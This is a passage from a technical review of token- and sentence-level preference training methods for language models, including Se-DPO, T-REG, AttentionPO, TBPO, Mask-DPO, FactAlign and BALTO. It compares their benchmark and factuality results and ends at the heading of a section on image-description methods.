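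Any method that computes its weights once assumes that the important tokens stay the same. *Se-DPO* (August 2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 preference pairs, recorded the token scores of 200 examples at 15 points, and ranked the tokens by the absolute value of their scores. Only 56% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end. The early scores were still informative, since chance alone would give 20%.

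The scores were also noisier where the reference model was less certain of the next word. The rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and the variation in a token's score late in training was 0.86. Words that carry facts often appear where the model is uncertain. For example, many cities are plausible after "She moved to", so the score of "London" may be among the least stable in the sentence.

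Se-DPO therefore updates the weights throughout training. A small neural network computes each token's weight from the size of its current score and the reference model's uncertainty, and the weights are rescaled to average 1 over each response. The network doesn't receive the score's sign. If DPO had correctly given "London" a strongly negative score, TGDPO and TIS-DPO would weaken the upward push on "London" in the chosen response, but Se-DPO could strengthen it.

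Se-DPO nevertheless achieved larger gains than TGDPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with pairs ranked by ArmoRM, Se-DPO's win rates were 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 43.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.8% and 36.2% for DPO and 42.5% and 40.5% for TGDPO. Its responses were about 20% longer than DPO's, but it still led DPO by nine points on AlpacaEval 2 after correcting for length. Se-DPO does not distinguish tokens that deserve credit from tokens that deserve blame, so this gain is very unlikely to come from protecting true claims in rejected responses.

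The paper argues that weights must change during training because a version with frozen weights won only 41.2% and 38.3%. But that version froze them at the end of a warm-up that covers about 4% of training, when the scores had barely moved from zero. TGDPO also uses frozen weights, but takes them from a finished model, and it did somewhat better. Se-DPO also did worse than DPO on MT-Bench, another test scored by a judge model, where its score out of 10 fell from 8.2 to 6.9. With PairRM's labels, its weakest categories were mathematics, reasoning and coding, with scores between 3.9 and 4.6, while it scored above 9 on writing.

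### Signals from prompts and attention

T-REG, the method of Zhou and colleagues, gets its token signal from the reference model without training another one. One prompt asks the model to rewrite a response so that it is more helpful, correct, coherent and concise, and another asks for a worse version. The model doesn't write either version. The researchers only compute how probable each existing token would be after each prompt, and set

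$$g_t = \sigma\Big(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{better}}, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{worse}}, y_{<t})}\Big) - 0.5,$$

which always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If "London" had a probability of 0.2 after the first prompt and 0.4 after the second, its signal would be −0.17. T-REG then adds to the DPO loss a term that raises the probability of tokens with positive signals and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. The strength of the term is $\alpha$ times $\sigma(-\Delta)$, the same factor that scales DPO's own updates.

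Because of that shared factor, the two gradients combine into TGDPO's weights, $1 + \alpha g_t$ in the chosen response and $1 - \alpha g_t$ in the rejected one. Zhou and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5, so every weight lies between 0.75 and 1.25. The update to "London" would be at least 92% of its usual size. T-REG can still change a model's behaviour over thousands of pairs, but it doesn't reverse the direction of the update that the label gives any token.

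They also tested a version without the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$. In that version, the token term does not shrink as the gap between the two responses grows, so it can eventually outweigh the label and lower the probability of a bad token in the chosen response. This comes closest to correcting individual tokens, but it hardly helped. Its win rates were 48.0% on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) and 35.1% on Arena-Hard, against 47.0% and 35.9% for DPO. Either the token signals were too inaccurate for overriding the label to help, or the unscaled term disrupted training in other ways.

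cDPO, by a group led by Zicheng Lin (2024), contrasts two models instead of two prompts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, describe it as comparing the probabilities that a positive and a negative model give to a token after the same text. Their own method, AttentionPO, uses attention, the numbers that determine how strongly a transformer draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. They show the reference model both responses and ask which is better. The attention from its one-token verdict to each response token, averaged over both orders of presentation and rescaled, becomes that token's weight.

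These weights vary far more than T-REG's. In the data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the most heavily weighted token in a response typically received about 30 times the average weight. The words with the highest weights included "Yes", "No" and "False", along with fragments of negations such as "doesn". This makes sense for questions with short answers, but attention has no sign either, so a wrong "Yes" in the chosen response would get an especially strong push upwards.

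AttentionPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 60.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 49.0% for DPO, but its win rate on Arena-Hard was slightly lower than DPO's (52.1% against 54.0%). With a different starting model, AttentionPO scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (21.6% against 22.9%) but higher on Arena-Hard (49.7% against 38.5%). Huang and colleagues also asked the model to divide responses into parts and rate the importance of each part from 1 to 5. This worked for a sixth of the data, and after five training passes on that portion, the model reached 58.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 61.4% on Arena-Hard.

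*Se-DPO* says that a large weight lets a token move further from the reference model, whereas Huang and colleagues derive that it holds the token closer. *Se-DPO*'s own reward formula supports Huang and colleagues, because it multiplies each log-ratio by the penalty at that position. A heavily weighted token therefore gets larger steps at first but needs a smaller total change to produce the same reward. Weighting may help mainly by changing which tokens move first, in which case its effect depends on when training stops.

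### TBPO: a separate comparison at every position

Nguyen and colleagues argue that reweighting is not enough, because the methods above still assume that people compare whole responses. Their method, TBPO (May 2026), applies the Bradley-Terry model to each pair of tokens in the same position. In the special case closest to DPO, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\sigma\big(\hat r_t^w - \hat r_t^l - b_t\big),$$

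where $T$ is the length of the shorter response. The term $b_t$ corrects for the fact that the two tokens follow different texts, one of which may already be more promising. One version of TBPO estimates it with a small extra network and another from the divergence between the trained model and the reference model. The published experiments use a more adjustable loss from the same family.

If each word is one token, TBPO would correctly compare "Warsaw" with "Vienna" in the Curie pair, but in the next sentences it would compare "London" with the "a" in "She trained as a surgeon". It would treat the chosen response as the winner at both positions. In DPO, a wide gap at "Warsaw" reduces the push on "London", but TBPO removes this effect by giving each position its own multiplier. This makes the problem that Gu and colleagues describe worse, unless the correction $b_t$ happens to offset it.

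Nguyen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way reaches the optimum at every token if preferences follow their token-level preference model. That preference model calculates the chance that one response beats another by multiplying its chances at every position. Two equally good responses of 40 tokens would each have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of beating the other. This product is better understood as the chance of winning at every position, which a label on whole responses does not show. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether ordinary preference data can teach a model the right credit.

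### The methods side by side

Zhou and colleagues trained several of these methods on the same ArmoRM-ranked pairs as T-REG, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tuned the competing token-level methods within their developers' recommended ranges. The table also includes SimPO, a response-level method that drops the reference model, divides a response's log-probability by its length, and requires a minimum gap between the two responses.

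| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 22.3% |
| TDPO, version 1 | 45.4% | 29.1% |
| TDPO, version 2 | 43.2% | 34.0% |
| DPO | 47.0% | 35.9% |
| SePO | 48.5% | 33.1% |
| RTO | 49.2% | 37.6% |
| T-REG with DPO's token scores | 49.8% | 36.9% |
| T-REG | 50.8% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 52.5% | 33.1% |

DPO accounts for 21 of the 24.8 points that T-REG gains on AlpacaEval 2, so most of the improvement comes without a token-level method. SimPO, which doesn't distinguish between tokens, does even better on AlpacaEval 2 but worse than DPO on Arena-Hard. Response-level changes can therefore move these benchmarks as much as token weights do.

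The ranking of these methods also varies between experiments. With Gemma-2-9B, RTO beat T-REG on Arena-Hard by 63.1% to 60.2% but scored below plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and SePO produced a model that no longer wrote sensible text. TDPO trailed DPO in this comparison and in Huang and colleagues' comparison. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, TDPO beat DPO on Llama 3 8B by an average of 1.7 points over six tests of general ability but trailed it on Mistral 7B.

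### What a gain from reused scores implies

When T-REG used DPO's token scores instead of its prompts, it still beat plain DPO by 2.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.0 on Arena-Hard. The token scores came from a model trained on preference labels, with no added information about individual tokens. This suggests that DPO had learned something about credit that a single training run does not fully use.

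A plausible mechanism is that a finished model's score for "London" reflects every pair that influenced similar text. When a second run uses this score as a weight, evidence from the other pairs reduces the mistaken push in this pair. Plain DPO cannot do this at the start of training, because its scores begin at zero. If this account is right, Rafailov and colleagues are right that credit emerges from response-level labels, even though, as Gu and colleagues say, the loss on each pair ignores it.

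However, the second run also adds training. RTO adds a stage of reinforcement learning, TGDPO needs one earlier DPO run, and TIS-DPO needs two. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain the gains, since Zhu and colleagues found that DPO trained until its loss levelled off fell to 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the starting model, and to 17.9% on Arena-Hard, below the starting model. TGDPO kept its full gains at that point. But its extra term pulls the new model towards an earlier one that was stopped while it still performed well, and this could prevent the decline even if the individual token scores were poor guides to credit.

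When Zhou and colleagues regularized DPO by adding ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, its results fell to 46.0% and 32.7%. The token signals therefore did something that this cruder regularization did not. They may still mainly direct training towards influential words, whether or not those words are right. The gains from Se-DPO and AttentionPO, whose weights have no sign, support this explanation.

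Differences in tuning are large enough to hide most of these gains or produce similar ones. Zhou and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using ArmoRM's rankings of five samples. Their DPO models had AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 46.0% and 40.8%, respectively, without length correction. TGDPO's 42.5% beat the 40.8% baseline in its own paper but not Zhou and colleagues' 46.0%. In the experiments with PairRM, changing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 improved DPO by 6.9 points, about three times the further gain from TGDPO.

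The large effect of the weights in TIS-DPO is stronger evidence, and I think it makes some usable credit in DPO's scores likely. But a few words that recur across many prompts, such as an opening refusal, often show whether a response is safe. Learning to assign credit to such words takes far fewer comparisons than learning to assign it to the city Curie moved to.

### Which of these papers measured factuality

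Most of the evidence concerns style and general helpfulness, as judged by other models. The main experiments on T-REG, TGDPO, Se-DPO and AttentionPO test instruction following, and those on TIS-DPO test safety, helpfulness and summaries. The TLRS-DPO paper also tests mathematics and shows one hallucinated phrase with a high risk score, but it has no factuality benchmark. Only Nguyen and colleagues used one, testing two starting models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

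| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 43.7 | 46.5 |
| DPO | 42.3 | 48.5 |
| TDPO | 43.5 | 51.8 |
| TIS-DPO | 45.9 | 49.9 |
| TBPO, version with the extra network | 44.5 | 53.4 |

All three token-level methods beat DPO on both models, by 1.2 to 4.9 points. Each result has a standard error of about 1.5, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The best method for one model was not the best for the other. TIS-DPO, the only one of the three that reuses DPO's scores, beat DPO by 3.6 points on Mistral and 1.4 on Llama.

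TruthfulQA also differs from the task in the Curie example. The version used in this test measures how much probability a model gives to prewritten true and false answers, most of them a sentence long. A model could score higher by giving less probability to popular myths, without becoming more accurate about the dates and places in a biography.

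## Masking sentences by their truth: the Mask-DPO experiment

The training methods in the previous section did not use information about which statements were true. Gu and colleagues added that information to the loss with Mask-DPO, which trains on preference pairs but leaves out the false sentences in the chosen response and the true sentences in the rejected one. They also trained the same model with ordinary DPO, so the experiment directly compares response-level labels with sentence-level labels.

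### From 32 answers to one training pair

The training set has 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics, such as people, places and events. The 177 test questions cover other topics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the 32 answers to each training question, and the annotator model, ANAH-v2, labelled their sentences.

The annotator, described in *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), first decides whether a sentence states any checkable fact. If so, it extracts the relevant passages from a reference document and compares the sentence with them. The possible labels are "no fact", "no hallucination", "contradictory" and "unverifiable". On a human-checked test set, the annotator chose the right label 89.55% of the time, compared with 86.97% for GPT-4. Its training data grew from about 12,000 sentences in a human-checked dataset to more than 822,000, most of them labelled by earlier versions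 of the annotator.

Mask-DPO counts the first two labels as correct and the other two as hallucinations. Gu and colleagues pair the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences, then drop a pair if the two answers are the same, the chosen one has no correct sentence, or the rejected one has no false sentence.

In a separate test, Gu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each test question from the untrained model and kept the best one. On average, 76.30% of the sentences in these best answers were correct. If the training questions are about as hard, roughly a quarter of the sentences in the chosen responses are false, as in the chosen Curie biography.

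### The masked loss

Let $a_i$ be 1 if the annotator finds a hallucination in sentence $s_i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\hat r_\theta(s_i)$ be the sum of the token scores in that sentence. Mask-DPO replaces the difference between the two implicit rewards with

$$\Delta_{\text{mask}} = \sum_i (1-a_i^w)\,\hat r_\theta(s_i^w) - \sum_j a_j^l\,\hat r_\theta(s_j^l),$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta_{\text{mask}})$. This is the weighted formula from the previous section with every weight set to 0 or 1.

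In the Curie pair, the mask keeps six of the eight sentences, and their tokens start with the same multipliers as in plain DPO. The tokens in the sentences about London and Irène get a multiplier of zero. The mask therefore stops this pair from making "London" more probable, but it doesn't make "London" less probable, even though the annotator has found the error. Mask-DPO does that only when the sentence appears in a rejected response.

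If the annotator is right, the mask removes the pushes in the wrong direction. In the earlier model of responses with 20 claims, a true claim got about 73 upward pushes and 27 downward ones per 100 appearances when developers kept the best and worst of 32 samples. The mask removes the 27 downward pushes, which raises the net number of upward pushes from 46 to 73.

The mask also provides a signal about errors that both responses share. Suppose both biographies had opened with "Marie Curie was born in Vienna in 1867." In plain DPO, the two pushes on this sentence cancel exactly. Mask-DPO leaves the sentence out of the chosen side and keeps it on the rejected side, so training makes it less probable. Comparing the two responses couldn't show that their shared opening is false. Mask-DPO therefore adds information that the response-level label doesn't contain, as well as dividing that label correctly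 among the sentences.

A sentence can still be too large a unit to label. The London sentence is right about the year and the subject Curie went to study, but the mask removes those words too. In the rejected biography, training pushes down the probability of both "Vienna" and the correct year after it. Sentences that mix correct and incorrect details are common, so Gu and colleagues' objection to labeling whole responses also applies, on a smaller scale, to labeling sentences. They acknowledge this and expect labels on clauses or phrases to work better.

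### Masked sentences remain in the context

The mask removes a sentence from the loss but leaves it in the text. "She moved to London" is still in the model's context when training raises the probability of the next sentence, about polonium and radium. This could train the model to return to correct statements after a mistake.

It can also go wrong when one sentence depends on another. Suppose the next sentence were "She completed her physics degree there in 1893." This is true if "there" means Paris, but false if the previous sentence said "London". The annotator receives the question, one sentence and the reference document, so it may approve the sentence without knowing what "there" refers to, and Mask-DPO would then reinforce a false statement.

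*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), a paper on models that describe images, criticises Mask-DPO for masking text without fully considering how the masked text affects learning. In the paper's own experiments, the choice of context strongly affected the trained model, even though the loss excluded it.

### Results with and without the mask

The table shows the results on the 177 test questions. The ANAH-v2 columns give the total number of sentences across all answers, and the FActScore columns give the average number of atomic facts per answer.

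| Training | ANAH-v2: correct / false | ANAH-v2 score | FActScore: correct / false | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 / 476 | 49.19% | 5.95 / 21.29 | 19.43% |
| DPO | 446.6 / 206 | 68.44% | 5.71 / 18.98 | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO | 547.6 / 161.4 | 77.53% | 5.90 / 18.59 | 25.56% |

Plain DPO accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement on both measures. The mask adds 9.1 percentage points by ANAH-v2 and 2.1 by FActScore.

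Plain DPO shortened the answers by 30%, from 937 sentences to about 653. The number of false sentences fell by 57%, while the number of correct ones fell by only 3%. If DPO had only made the model write less, both would have fallen in similar proportions. FActScore shows the same pattern more weakly, with 11% fewer false facts and 4% fewer correct ones. Response-level labels therefore taught the model to leave out false statements much more often than true ones, on topics it had not seen in training.

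By FActScore, the mask's additional effect is small, with 0.2 more correct facts and 0.4 fewer false ones per answer. Gu and colleagues report averages over five repetitions but no measure of spread. If the FActScores of individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 177 questions would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Chance could then explain part of the 2.1-point gain, but it is much less likely to explain the 9.1-point gain.

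Some of the larger gain may come from sentences without facts. Mask-DPO produced 101 more correct sentences than plain DPO, or about 0.6 per answer, but only 0.2 more correct facts per answer. ANAH-v2 counts a sentence such as "I hope this helps" as correct. Plain DPO pushes the probability of such sentences up in chosen responses and down in rejected ones, whereas Mask-DPO only pushes it up. Gu and colleagues print an example answer from the trained model, about a Māori pendant called a hei-tiki, which introduces "some key facts" and ends with a hope that the explanation helps. They don't break down the results by label, which would show how common such sentences are.

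### Biographies and the FactTune baseline

Gu and colleagues also compare Mask-DPO with FactTune, Tian and colleagues' method, which applies plain DPO to responses ranked by FActScore. In its original tests, FactTune raised the average number of correct facts in biographies written by Llama-2 7B from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered the number of false ones from 5.2 to 2.0. Human fact-checkers confirmed a similar improvement for Llama-1 7B, rating its biographies 58.2% accurate before FactTune and 84.6% accurate after.

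Those models had been trained on biographies of other people. For their own comparison, Gu and colleagues applied FactTune to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested both FactTune and Mask-DPO on 183 biographies. The Mask-DPO model had not been trained on biographies.

| Training | Correct facts per answer | False facts per answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.29% |
| FactTune | 15.93 | 23.97 | 37.97% |
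| Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.39% |

Mask-DPO scores 1.4 points higher than FactTune and almost matches the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (40.47%). However, its biographies contain 28% fewer correct facts and 52% fewer false ones than the untrained model's. Readers who want a short, reliable answer would probably prefer these biographies, but those who want a full account of someone's life might not.

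Averaging the accuracy of each answer hides some of the difference between the two methods. That average puts them 1.4 points apart, but dividing the average number of correct facts by the average total gives 39.9% for FactTune and 44.4% for Mask-DPO, a gap of 4.5 points.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the mask, because the two methods also used different annotators to select training pairs. Gu and colleagues did not report how plain DPO with ANAH-v2's labels performs on biographies. It might match Mask-DPO there, or do worse than FactTune.

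### Training and testing with the same annotator

Gu and colleagues used ANAH-v2 to choose the pairs, mask the sentences and score the test that shows the larger gain. ANAH-v2 had also been trained on data from the same domain as the test questions. If it wrongly marks certain kinds of sentence as correct, training can teach the model to write more of them, and the test will count them as correct too. Choosing the best of 32 answers makes this worse, because an answer can be chosen because ANAH-v2 missed its errors. Gu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and added FActScore as a check.

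The choice of annotator strongly affects the scores. On the 177 test questions, FactTune scored 56.83% by ANAH-v2, while plain DPO on pairs selected by ANAH-v2 scored 68.44%, a difference of 11.6 points, which is larger than the gain from the mask. By FActScore, the two models were only 0.8 points apart (22.67% and 23.43%). Plain DPO scored higher on both measures, which Gu and colleagues take as evidence that the model did not exploit the annotator's mistakes. But the gap under ANAH-v2 is about 15 times as large, so some of it may come from the model adapting to that annotator. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, re-ran five other methods and similarly found that the choice of judge changed the scores more than any of the methods did.

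The mask accounts for a similar share of the total improvement on both measures, 32% by ANAH-v2 and 35% by FActScore. If adaptation to ANAH-v2 inflated the mask's benefit, it appears to have inflated plain DPO's benefit in about the same proportion.

### Missing controls

The experiment has no control that masks the same number of tokens at random, which matters because any mask changes the strength of training as well as its direction. Suppose training has shifted every token equally in the direction given by its label, so that $\Delta$ is 1 in plain DPO. If a mask removes a quarter of the tokens from each response, $\Delta$ is only 0.75, and the multiplier on the remaining tokens is 19% larger. Gu and colleagues do not correct for the number of tokens in the loss, so a different $\beta$ or learning rate might give plain DPO part of the same benefit.

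*GAW-PO* ran this kind of control for its own method, which reduces the push on rejected tokens when pushing them down would also harm the chosen response. With a very small $\beta$ of 0.002, plain DPO lost almost all of its performance on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average of the method's own weights, raised the average score to 45.7. Random weights gave 44.5, and the method's own weights gave 47.8. Weaker pushes were enough to prevent the collapse, and choosing which tokens to push less added about two points, more than half of which came from a single coding test. At an ordinary $\beta$, where plain DPO is stable, weaker pushes may matter less.

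Other results show that removing tokens does not always help. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that masking about 50 of the most frequent tokens raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.4% to 53.1%, while masking 50 random tokens left it at 50.2%. But if the random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, most would have been rare, so masking them would have removed far less text. In *TD-DPO* (2026), which trains models for dialogue in autism therapy, removing the tokens shared by both responses lowered the main score from 92.3 to 87.9 and made the output longer and more repetitive.

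The appendix of the Mask-DPO paper compares it with other training methods on the same test, scored by ANAH-v2. TDPO, which uses no truth labels, scored 70.95%, so it achieved only about a quarter of the mask's gain. SePO scored 58.45%, but the model that supplied its token scores had not trained on this task. (SePO's printed sentence counts imply a score of about 29%, so at least one of its figures is wrong.)

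The evidence from other base models is also limited. Gu and colleagues trained InternLM2-7B with the mask in a different experiment, and it scored between 64% and 67%, but they don't report a result without the mask for comparison. They also applied Mask-DPO to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning it on the chosen responses, and it reached 76.67%. The method therefore works with more than one starting model, but the evidence that the mask improves on plain DPO comes from one model and one set of questions.

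### What the nine points say about credit

Gu and colleagues can reply that their comparison held the base model, the questions and the annotator constant. If plain DPO had already learned everything it could learn from the sentence labels, removing the training updates that pushed in the wrong direction should not have helped. The masked model wrote more correct sentences and made fewer errors, so it did not improve its score just by saying less. On this view, any credit that plain DPO assigns is incomplete at the amount of data developers actually use.

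Defenders of plain DPO can point out that the two runs received different information. The untrained model's answers average about five sentences, so a typical pair gives Mask-DPO about ten verdicts in addition to the one comparison that DPO receives. Rafailov and colleagues' derivation describes a model that has fitted every possible comparison, so it doesn't predict that response-level labels will match sentence labels on 8,046 questions. One would expect the selective loss of false sentences if DPO had assigned some credit correctly. The experiment can't show whether that credit is visible in individual words, because Gu and colleagues did not examine the token scores of either model.

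The masked objective also differs from DPO's in a way that more data would not remove. As *GAW-PO* notes about its own weights, a weighted sum of token log-ratios is no longer the log-ratio of two complete response probabilities, so DPO's derivation does not cover it. A lasting advantage for Mask-DPO would not prove that DPO assigns credit incorrectly for its own objective, because the masked objective may describe factual accuracy better.

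Training can still harm the model when the sentence labels are correct. In one run, Gu and colleagues gave the model the reference document when it wrote the chosen responses but not the rejected ones. The mask still kept only sentences labelled correct in the chosen responses and false ones in the rejected responses. But the score fell to 39.43%, about ten points below the untrained model, and the answers more than doubled in length. Gu and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two prompts caused the harm. The model may also have learned to make claims that its earlier training did not support, as in the similar experiment by Lin and colleagues.

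The choice of samples can matter as much as the mask. When Gu and colleagues sampled the training answers at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 0.8, Mask-DPO scored 67.96%, slightly below plain DPO at 0.8. The lower temperature makes the answers less varied, which probably gives the model fewer chances to compare a true claim with a false one.

Because the test topics were new, the improvement cannot consist mainly of corrected facts from the training set. Gu and colleagues propose that training changes how strongly the model associates related topics, and that this change spreads to neighbouring topics. To test this, they divided the training topics into two halves, one that Llama represented as close to the test topics and one that it represented as distant. Mask-DPO scored 73.43% after training on the close half and 68.94% after training on the distant half. When they used another model's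 representations to divide the topics, the difference was less than one point. These results fit the earlier calculation, in which updates spread between texts that the network represents similarly. But all these runs used the mask, so they don't show whether plain DPO spreads credit less well.

Gu and colleagues also trained Mask-DPO on less data, which shows roughly how much the mask helps. With one question per topic instead of three, Mask-DPO scored 69.03%, slightly more than plain DPO on the full set. With all three questions but only a third of the topics, it scored 65.04%, and with two thirds, 71.56%. Plain DPO therefore needed between two and three times as many questions to reach the same score. Mask-DPO was still gaining four to six points with each additional third of the data, so it had not reached its limit. They trained plain DPO only on the full set, so it is unclear whether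 more response-level labels would close the gap.

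## Other training methods that label individual claims

The evidence that Mask-DPO outperforms plain DPO comes from one model and one set of questions. Other methods also train on labels for parts of a response, some for text and some for image descriptions. The case for finer labels would be stronger if they helped there too. But these methods often make two other changes, either of which could improve a model by itself. They sample training responses from the model being trained, so that training works on errors that model makes, and they build pairs whose responses differ in only one place, so that even a response-level label identifies the right words.

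### FactAlign: a label for every sentence

In a chosen response, Mask-DPO leaves a false sentence out of the loss. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, label such a sentence as bad and push its probability down. They build on KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad and so needs no pairs. KTO compares a response's implicit reward with a baseline. Leaving out constants that weight the two labels, the losses are

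$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = 1-\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = 1-\sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big),$$

where $z_0$ is the average KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. The push on a response is strongest when its implicit reward is near the baseline and fades as the reward moves away in either direction.

Since KTO doesn't need pairs, any labelled piece of text can be a training example. FactAlign treats each sentence as a response to the prompt plus the sentences before it. GPT-3.5 splits the sentence into atomic facts and checks them against Wikipedia, and the sentence is labelled good only if every fact passes. The loss is the KTO loss on the whole response plus twice the average KTO loss on its sentences.

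In the chosen Curie biography, the sentence about London therefore gets a downward push from its own label and an upward push from the label of the whole response. With the published settings and equal weights for good and bad labels, the upward push on each token starts at 0.025, and the downward push starts at 0.25 divided by the number of sentences. The downward push therefore starts out larger in a biography of four sentences but smaller in any response of more than ten. FactAlign marks a response as good only if it contains at least 60 facts, so nearly all of its good responses must have more than ten sentences. In those responses, the sentence label at first weakens the wrong upward push but doesn't reverse it.

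The minimum of 60 facts follows from FactAlign's rule that a good response must have an F1@100 score above 0.75. F1@100 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, and recall, which rises with the number of supported facts up to 100. The table shows how the scores of Gemma-2B, a small open model, changed as Huang and Chen added each part of the training.

| Training | F1@100 | Precision |
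|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 61.7 | 77.4 |
| With general preference data | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| With response-level factuality labels too | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| With sentence-level labels too | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| With two more rounds of new samples | 86.5 | 79.6 |

The sentence labels added 4.0 points to F1@100 and 5.2 to precision. Without them, the trained model was less precise than before preference training, because it had mainly learned to state more facts. This supports finer labels, but the response label also rewards long answers with many supported facts, while the sentence label rewards only precision. Labelling whole responses by their precision might therefore have produced some of the same gain. Huang and Chen report that training only on such labels gave the highest precision of the mixtures they tried, but they did not test the sentence loss in that setting.

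The gain is also about as large as the effect of tuning the threshold for a good response. Moving the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65 lowered performance by 2.8 points, and moving it to 0.85 lowered performance by 3.4. Huang and Chen found that the sentence-level loss occasionally made training unstable.

### BALTO: penalising only the wrong words

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, use finer labels in reinforcement learning. Their starting point is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one a reward $r_i$. The advantage of response $i$ is

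$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and every token in the response receives this same advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, and it limits how far each update can go. Suppose that two of eight responses are free of errors and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The two good responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. A single wrong word in one of the six therefore lowers the probability of every true statement around it, which is the same problem that Gu and colleagues see in DPO.

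BALTO's tasks require answers to rely only on a document supplied with the question. In a set of financial questions, hallucinated tokens made up only 2.8% of the average answer from Qwen3-8B, but 95% of the groups of eight answers contained at least one with an error. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B checks the claims and marks the smallest group of tokens responsible for each error. Each of those tokens gets an advantage of −1. Tokens in true claims share a positive advantage whose total equals the negative total in size, and all other tokens get zero.

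If "London" is one token and the true claims in the biography cover 20 tokens, "London" gets −1 and each of the 20 gets +0.05. The rest of the false claim gets zero, so BALTO doesn't lower the probability of the correct words in it. An answer without errors produces no update, which removes an incentive to pad answers with safe statements.

Li and colleagues compared BALTO with GRPO, using the same verifier for both. One version of GRPO rewarded only answers without errors, and the other rewarded the share of correct claims. The table shows the percentage of answers without hallucinations. For GRPO, each row gives the result of the better version.

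| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ConFiQA | 68.2 | 94.5 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, RAGTruth | 40.4 | 92.0 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, FinLLM-Eval | 34.6 | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ConFiQA | 80.3 | 97.8 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, RAGTruth | 62.2 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, FinLLM-Eval | 57.1 | 82.0 | 88.7 |

BALTO did better in all six rows, by 0.8 to 6.7 points. But response-level rewards alone account for at least 79% of the improvement in every row, and for 99% of it on the financial questions with the larger model. BALTO also did better in most checks that did not use the training verifier. Qwen3-8B answered 80.2% of the ConFiQA questions correctly after BALTO and 74.4% after the better version of GRPO. In side-by-side comparisons, DeepSeek-V3.2 usually chose BALTO's answers, but it chose those of one GRPO version on the financial questions with the smaller model.

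All these methods reduced the information in the models' answers. On the financial questions, only 42% of the smaller model's answers after BALTO kept enough of the information in the untrained model's answers. The paper multiplies this percentage by the percentage of answers without hallucinations, and the untrained 4B model beats every trained version on this combined score in two of the three tests. The comparison favours the untrained model, though, because its answers are the standard for information and so automatically score 100%.

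BALTO's ablations show that finer labels can also do worse than response-level ones. Penalising every token in a false claim, instead of only the wrong words, reduced the share of error-free answers to the financial questions from 92.5% to 82.4%. GRPO scored 91.7% without any token labels. Removing the positive advantages gave 78.2%. Giving every token in a true claim a fixed advantage gave 40.6% when the advantage was 0.3 and 49.6% when it was 1. FSPO, an earlier method that adjusts GRPO's advantages using a check of each step, reached 59.4%. So the labels helped only when BALTO applied them to the exact words and balanced the penalties with rewards. This result is relevant to Mask-DPO, which lowers the probability of whole sentences in the rejected response.

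Errors in the labels also lowered the share of error-free answers. Relabelling 20% of the tokens in true claims as hallucinated reduced it to 76.5%, while missing 20% of the hallucinated tokens reduced it only to 87.5%. The first test introduced many more wrong labels, because true tokens are so much more common that a fifth of them can outnumber all the hallucinated tokens.

Li and colleagues attribute BALTO's advantage partly to steadier training. They prove that its updates vary less than GRPO's if four times the average squared number of hallucinated tokens is less than the response length. With 2.8% of tokens hallucinated, this can hold only for responses of up to about 330 tokens. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and on RAGTruth they measured gradients seven to eleven times smaller for BALTO than for the response-level methods.

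### RLHF-V and OPA-DPO: corrected image descriptions

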